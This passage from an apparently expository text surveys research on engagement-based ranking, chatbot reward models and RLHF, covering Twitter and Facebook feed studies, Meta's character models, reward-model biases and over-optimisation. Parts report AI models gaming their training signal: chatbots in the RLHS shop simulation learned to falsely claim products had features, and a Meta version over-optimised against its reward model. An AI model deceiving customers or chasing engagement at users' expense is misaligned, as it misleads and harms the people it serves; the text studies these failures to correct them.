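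Engagement is a much better guide to what users value when little of the content is hard to put down and all of it has roughly the same value, because visits then get longer mainly when users have more to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies could survey a small number of users to find out whether this is true of their product. If people say they meant to view five items but the log shows 14, the content is very tempting. Eliminating that excess would be a poor goal, though, since someone who never visits has no excess either.

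The model assumes that people decide deliberately whether to open the app and act on impulse only once they are using it. If they also open it out of habit, frequent visits are weaker evidence that the app does them good.

### Ranking tweets by engagement or by what people say they want

The best direct comparison of the two signals comes from Twitter, now called X. Its ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person and hid them from view. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

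Participants then judged all of these tweets, about 20 each, in random order. For each one, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it attacked the other side. The table shows how Twitter's selection differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely judgments of the chronological tweets varied.

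| Outcome | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

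People slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking overall, so it was showing them some things they wanted. But they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users were happy with the angrier political tweets.

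Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter selected, and they made readers happier.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility fell because the new selection contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The calmer feed that people had asked for was therefore also more one-sided. The team could reduce this problem by choosing the less hostile tweet when two had the same score. Hostility then fell sharply, and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

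The drawback may be smaller on a real platform, which has far more than 20 tweets to choose from. Half of this pool came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one moment in each person's feed. It is less clear whether such feeds have a lasting effect on people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite Facebook and Instagram experiments of up to three months that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties.

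A later two-month experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that ranked the most prolific posters and toxic posts lower (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. Ziv Epstein of Stanford and co-authors found that X's feed still put engagement first, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The feed also showed more ragebait to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

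### Five likes for an angry face

Engagement signals can also fail to distinguish strong feeling from liking. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. According to Nieman Lab, the company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to a Machine Learning Times article of the same title.

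When Facebook ranked individual posts, 100 "angry" reactions helped a post as much as 500 likes. Across the feed as a whole, though, the weights mostly promoted posts that people loved, as the magazine Reason pointed out, because users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reports that the company did so after gathering a lot of evidence that users didn't like seeing "angry" reactions.

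### An early chatbot experiment

A chatbot can write whatever keeps people talking, while a feed can only promote posts that somebody has already written. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to keep people talking on Chai, an app where users chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. They left the chatbot unchanged but had it write four answers to each message, and a small reward model chose which one to send.

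The team trained three reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the answer without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The team then randomly assigned new users to one of these models or to none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
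|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best model would raise that to about 13%. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points each way, so the third model's lead over the second could be chance.

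Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back. A user who asks for a new answer is judging that answer, whereas a user may end a conversation because they have to go to work. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the team delayed answers by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

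The experiment also shows why developers find behavioural data attractive. Chai asked for star ratings on only 5% of answers, and 84% of the ratings it received were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings made conversations 1.2% longer, within the margin of error. Continuation labels cost nothing to collect, and the team could train on up to 24 million of them. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

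Irvine and colleagues considered engagement the right goal for a chatbot meant to entertain, but they did not ask whether the people who kept using it were glad they had.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has since pursued the same goal with larger models and for much longer. In CharacterFlywheel, the project that also tested how to use raters' labels, Nie and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and built 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. They tested each of the next eight in a seven-day A/B test, which typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one.

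The two main measures in the tests were breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who engaged at all. The table shows the change in each. It also shows how often the reward model scored the new model's answer above the old one's, called the win rate, for prompts from real users and for prompts from internal testing.

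| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
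| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight models improved both breadth and depth. In their figures, seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both. Some of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

New picture features and the training method contributed to these gains, along with better use of feedback. Nie and colleagues credit the 1.7% gain in breadth to a version 9 feature that let users ask a character for pictures. They say version 10 improved mainly because characters began sending pictures unasked. In the team's comparison of training methods, a model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth than one trained on conversations with older versions.

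Meta trained its characters mainly with a reward based on the hired raters' choices, and did not train them directly on time spent. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a reply within ten minutes. It used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and replies, and only to help select good answers for the next version to imitate.

Real engagement still shaped the result through the A/B tests. For example, the team switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after the new one raised breadth by 1.5%. Keeping only the changes that increase engagement slowly optimises for it, even if no reward model predicts it.

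### Cheerful answers, emojis and "OMG"

The share of the characters' answers with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share with a preachy tone fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. On prompts from real users, refusals of harmless requests fell from 49% in version 9 to 20% in version 15. Answers also got slightly shorter, from 52 tokens on average to 45, so training for engagement doesn't have to make a chatbot's answers longer.

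The characters also learned to overuse some phrases. At one stage, "OMG" appeared in about 4% of answers, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. The team cut such phrases by 60%, partly by removing them from its training data.

Nie and colleagues also describe a sharp rise in emojis around versions 11 and 12, which they corrected by changing the raters' guidelines and the mix of data. Their figures for each version don't match this account, since they show emojis in 28% of version 1's answers but only 16% to 17% of answers from versions 11 and 12.

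In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and training strengthened this tendency. The team therefore had to clean up the training conversations as well as the reward.

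Some other abilities declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, down from 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% on a programming test, down from 86.0%. By version 14, the mathematics score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the programming score had fallen further, to 55.8%. These declines would matter to a company that wanted one model for both conversation and work, though perhaps not much to someone chatting with a fictional detective.

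### What went wrong with version 12

When the reward model compared version 12's answers with its predecessor's, version 12 won on 70.7% of prompts from real users, the highest rate of any version. But in the A/B test, breadth of engagement barely changed and depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error.

Nie and colleagues conclude that they had trained too hard against the reward model, the same over-optimisation that OpenAI had seen in its early work on summaries. There had been a warning sign before the test, when the reward model scored version 12 above the older version in only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from internal testing.

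The team now treats a large difference between the two win rates as a warning sign. It also set a limit of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and says that versions 13 to 15 respected it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit, at 66.5%, and did very well. The difference between the two win rates looks like a better guide, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, although one failure is little evidence for either rule.

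### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta had millions of real reactions. In a small study, its predictions of thumbs-ups and replies mostly matched the raters' reward model on which version was better. Nie and colleagues still decided against using these predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, citing the failure of version 12 and four biases in the data.

The first is delay. Users often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer it made possible. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore undervalues questions and favours long answers. Someone who asks a character to plan a child's birthday party would get a full plan straight away, even if the character should first have asked how old the child was.

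Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night. The reward model learns to give high scores to flattery and, as in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, to farewells.

The mix of conversations also introduces bias. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and requests for pictures. Suppose that 5% of role-play answers get a thumbs-up and 1% of picture answers do. A reward model can then predict thumbs-ups fairly well just by recognising role-play, without learning what makes an answer good. If a chatbot trained against that reward model could steer a conversation towards role-play, its score might rise even if the user had wanted a picture.

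Finally, the predictions depend too much on the user's mood in earlier messages. A user who is already delighted may react well to a mediocre answer, and an annoyed user may ignore a good one. The reward model then scores the latest answer too high or too low because of what came before it.

Hired raters avoid some of these problems because they compare two answers to the same message, so the user's mood and the type of conversation are the same for both. But the raters are guessing what will engage somebody else. Meta trained mostly on their guesses and checked the result against real behaviour.

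### Heavy use and users' welfare

Meta's A/B tests lasted a week and measured use. Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether users felt better, regretted the time they spent or saw less of their friends. The averages also don't show whose behaviour changed. Suppose ten people each send ten messages a day. Depth rises by 20% if all of them start sending 12, but also if nine carry on as before and the tenth starts sending 30. The second case is more worrying, but a gain of 19.4% could come from either.

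Chatbots can help lonely people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students who received a wellness app with an AI companion reported better well-being than those who did not. In another study, texting daily with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

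In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for participants' initial scores.

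This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to chat. Someone having a bad month might have both used the chatbot more and felt lonelier. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the study's preregistered questions, which concern the type of voice and conversation rather than the amount of use. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

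The random assignment of voices is more useful for judging engaging design. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for text. At equal amounts of daily use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, so a more engaging chatbot is not necessarily worse for its users per minute of use. But the engaging voice also led people to spend more time, and a comparison at equal use leaves out any harm from the extra minutes. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether participants would have been better off without one.

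*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again later. Those who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it later, so a company that measured retention would have counted them as successes. But people who were heavily engaged at the second survey reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

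The associations were small, and almost two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey. The researchers accounted for people's earlier well-being, but they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so losing touch with friends could have led people to use the app more, or using the app more could have led them to neglect friends. In another study, *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), users of AI companions valued the emotional support but expressed more distress of several kinds on social media than comparable people did.

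None of these studies compared a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for something else. Meta's A/B tests already assign people at random to different models. If the company kept each group on its assigned model for several months and asked a sample of both groups about their friendships and regrets, it could find out whether the model people use more is also better for them.

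## Which traits reward models pick up from the labels

Even millions of labels cover a tiny share of the answers a model could write, so a reward model has to estimate what people would think of the rest.

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it can already represent an answer's subject, tone and format before it is trained on any labels. The developer adds a part that outputs a score, and training adjusts how much these traits count towards that score. The model then scores a new answer based on the traits it shares with answers that people have judged.

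Suppose raters compare pairs of cover letters. In every pair, one letter mentions the applicant's payroll experience and is also 100 words longer, and raters pick it 88% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its score should be 2 points higher. In a simplified reward model, the score is

$$r = w_1 \times (\text{mentions payroll}) + w_2 \times (\text{length in hundreds of words})$$

Any two weights that add up to 2 predict the labels equally well. If both start at zero, training raises them at the same rate and each ends at 1. If the policy then writes a letter that leaves out the payroll experience but runs 200 words longer than one that includes it, the longer letter scores 2 − 1 = 1 point higher, so the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer it. The raters never saw such a pair, and they may have cared only about the payroll experience.

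### Length

To measure how much length itself matters, a developer needs some pairs in which the better letter is shorter. Suppose raters pick the letter with the payroll experience 88% of the time when it is 100 words longer, and 62% of the time when it is 100 words shorter. The score gaps are then 2.0 and 0.5:

$$w_1 + w_2 = 2.0, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = 0.5$$

The payroll experience is therefore worth 1.25 points, and 100 extra words are worth 0.75.

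The developer can remove the bias by including the length term during training and dropping it when scoring the policy's answers, much as Arena corrects its rankings for style. It can also discard pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, as Meta did for its AI characters. Neither method works if the better answer is always longer, because the developer then can't tell from the labels how much of the preference is about length.

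Longer answers often have other traits in common, and correcting for length doesn't remove the effect of those traits. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) held word count constant and still found strong preferences about format. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points on Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. A policy trained on those labels could learn to turn everything into a list without making its answers longer.

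### Finding out what a dataset rewards

A developer can correct for length only after suspecting that it matters. Movva and colleagues designed a method that finds influential traits without requiring a list of candidates in advance.

To capture how the two answers in each pair differ, the team uses an embedding model to convert each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that reconstructs each difference using about four of its 32 features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the team drops features whose descriptions don't fit.

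Up to this point the method doesn't use the labels, so a developer can check a set of answers before paying anyone to judge them. It finds only the traits on which raters could have expressed a preference. PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

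To find out which traits people favoured, the team fits

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z$ is how much more of a trait answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. If $\beta$ is positive, answers with more of the trait tend to win at equal length. This is a correlation, so the trait may not be what raters cared about. But a reward model can learn to credit it either way.

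The team applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some results for five of them. In the Reddit dataset, the preferred answer is the comment with more upvotes.

| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
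| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
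| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses slang | +7 |

The result for sustainability shows how a reward model could learn the wrong lesson. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the person had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still mark sustainability down even when it is relevant, such as when someone asks how to cut a factory's emissions. Similarly, Anthropic's raters wanted helpful answers where possible, but a model could learn from their choices never to admit doubt.

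Raters in different datasets also preferred opposite traits. The team compared the datasets directly by having a language model judge which answer showed more of each trait in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than any other trait tested. Reddit users preferred answers that stressed harms and drawbacks, while Community Alignment's raters preferred answers that didn't.

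Developers often mix datasets like these, so opposite preferences may cancel out, or the larger dataset's preference may win. Raters within one dataset can also disagree. The team estimates that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, while the majority strongly preferred lists.

The traits capture only part of what a reward model learns. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted Arena's votes with a score of 0.700, close to a trained reward model's 0.716. On Anthropic's data, the traits scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the list leaves out most of what the reward model used there.

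### Reversing 1,000 votes

Few developers would want to train on Arena's preference against refusals. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer properly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

The team trained a small Llama reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), in which a reward model must give the best of four answers the highest score. The model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The team then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its results in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

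This repair is effective and takes few resources, but the test may overstate its benefit. According to Malik and colleagues, each safety question has one refusal, which is always the correct answer, and three answers that comply. A reward model that favoured every refusal would therefore get a perfect score on these questions, and no other part of the benchmark is designed to detect needless refusals. The team also didn't train a policy against the repaired reward model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a chatbot would become safer or just less willing to help.

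Reversing the votes also changed the chatbot ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Counting the values in a dataset

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examines which human values appear in preference data. Five of the researchers sorted 6,501 examples from Anthropic's dataset by hand into seven categories derived from the philosophical literature. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the examples, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, well-being and peace for 6%, and justice and human or animal rights for 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these judgments, with an accuracy of about 80%, and applied it to the whole of Anthropic's dataset and two others. Knowledge and information dominated all three.

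These figures reflect what the conversations cover more than what the labels reward. The classifier's counts combine Anthropic's chosen and rejected answers, and for a set of OpenAI comparisons they include only the first answer of each pair. Even if justice came up in only 3% of conversations, a reward model could learn to favour fairness if raters always picked the fairer answer. But it would have few examples to learn from, so any leanings it started with could have more influence.

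An audit of the labels can miss leanings that a reward model picks up from other sources. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead looks for features inside the reward model. The features that rose with human preference included one for structured technical content and another for ethical matters such as privacy and respect.

### Values inherited from the language model

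In the cover-letter example, both weights started at zero. If the underlying language model already scored longer letters higher, the length weight might instead start at 1. Training on pairs in which the better letter is always longer would then raise both weights by 0.5, to 0.5 for the payroll experience and 1.5 for length. This reward model would predict every label as well as the original one, but it would give the padded letter a lead of 2.5 points instead of 1.

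Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten leading reward models had inherited biases from the models they were built on, either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They compared the scores the reward models gave to different one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists distinguish between agency, which concerns individual goals such as freedom and success, and communion, which concerns relationships such as love and friendship. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did.

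The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency for the Llama-based ones. But the difference appeared even between two reward models that one developer had trained on identical preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based one gave them to versions of "Freedom".

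The team found the same split in the language models themselves. Using the same mathematics as DPO, they took the difference between two models' log probabilities as a score. By this score, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

To see how much preference data it takes to reduce the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same labels and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. They also compared sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. Larger sets narrowed the gap more, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it.

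That number is not a general threshold. The team also tested a Qwen model that leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs didn't close its gap with either of the other models. Reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the original language model. Christian and colleagues tested mainly one-word answers and didn't train policies against their reward models, so the effect on ordinary conversations is uncertain.

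### The over-optimisation curve

A reward model's mistakes do more damage the harder a developer trains against it, because the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then either selected answers that a smaller model scored highly or trained a policy to produce them, and treated the large model's score as true quality.

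One way to optimise is to write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the result moves from what the starting model would normally write. The team measured this distance as

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

and found that true quality, relative to the starting model, followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

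Here $a$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the curve gives these values:

| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at a distance of 2 and returns to its starting level at 4. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop at 150 answers. Similarly, version 12 of Meta's characters won on the reward model's scores but had disappointing results in the A/B test.

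The team chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, $d(a - b\ln d)$, but needed a much greater distance for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method can't be inferred from a safe distance for the other.

Random error alone might not make quality fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. On average, half of any rise in the score is then a real improvement, so quality keeps rising, but half as fast as the score. Quality would fall only with a different kind of noise or a more systematic error. For example, if the score favors length, a policy could keep lengthening a cover letter that is already too long.

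More labels and larger reward models both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Adding the standard penalty for moving away from the starting model left true quality unchanged at any given distance from that model, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

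Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given number of labels can take a policy. Under simplified assumptions, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the divergence, which corresponds to $d^2$ above. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Labels also have sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to this expression and $K$ were large, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%.

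In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely matched the predicted dependence on $M$. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and human labels may behave differently. The team also selected or reweighted ready-made answers instead of training a policy.

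### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it scores the better answer higher. Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy", because the policy that results from training is what matters.

A reward model's accuracy predicts results better for some uses than for others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

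The team then used 17 reward models to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores tended to predict worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe of a top-ranked reward model, instead of downloading the finished one.

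The link is weak partly because accuracy measures only the order of the scores. A reward model could rank every pair correctly while giving all the answers nearly the same score, which would provide only a weak training signal. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) as finding that the spread of scores across a policy's answers also affects the result of training.

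Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few even help. For example, ranking two answers in the wrong order should matter little if the policy would almost never write either of them. Adjusting accuracy for the harm each error does usually improved its correlation with the trained model's performance, though the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* also reports a closer match with trained policies' performance than other benchmarks achieve, by testing for individual users' tastes.

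A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In the first cover-letter example, a model that gave credit for length would rank every pair in the data correctly, and the flaw would appear only when the policy started padding its answers. *R-Align* (2026) tests for this in reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone weakly predicted how well the trained policies performed. A score that also considered whether the reasoning was sound correlated at 0.947 with their performance on one benchmark. Most reward models output only a number, so developers can't apply this check to them directly.

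## Later judgments, written rules and AI labels

Raters and users usually react to an answer before anyone knows how it turned out. A more accurate reward model doesn't solve this problem, because it only predicts those early reactions better. Developers can instead collect judgments later, write rules for what a good answer should do, or have an AI model choose between answers in a person's place. People still have to decide which outcomes count, what the rules should be and when to trust the AI's choices.

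### Judging after the purchase

For *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop where a chatbot can please customers with false answers. A customer might want the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop has three televisions, and only the chatbot can see their features. The customer asks it questions, then buys a television or leaves.

The team scored how much each customer actually benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

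A large Llama model played the customers. It talked to two shops' chatbots and chose the one with the better service, and the team trained small Llama chatbots on 10,000 such choices. In one version the simulated customer chose straight after the conversations. In the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The second method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

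| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction rating | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight feedback removes the reward for such claims because the chatbot can influence what the customer buys, but not whether the television has 8K resolution.

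The team then tested two of its chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped for an assigned product and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, they rated the service again and chose whether to keep their purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
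| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them. This study is stronger evidence than the simulation, although it took about five minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

Hindsight feedback also reflects only what people find out. In one case a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and could confirm that the racks were adjustable, but didn't learn that a cheaper machine had them too. The team also tried showing the judge the facts about all three products, but outside a simulation people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen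 differently.

### Crediting one answer for a distant outcome

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement how it would measure satisfaction or over what period. Both choices matter because someone may come back every day for a month without being glad they did, and a month may be too short to judge career advice.

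Liang and colleagues worked out how much a judge can miss by stopping too early. Suppose each step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the judge sees $N$ steps. The error in comparing two chatbots is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

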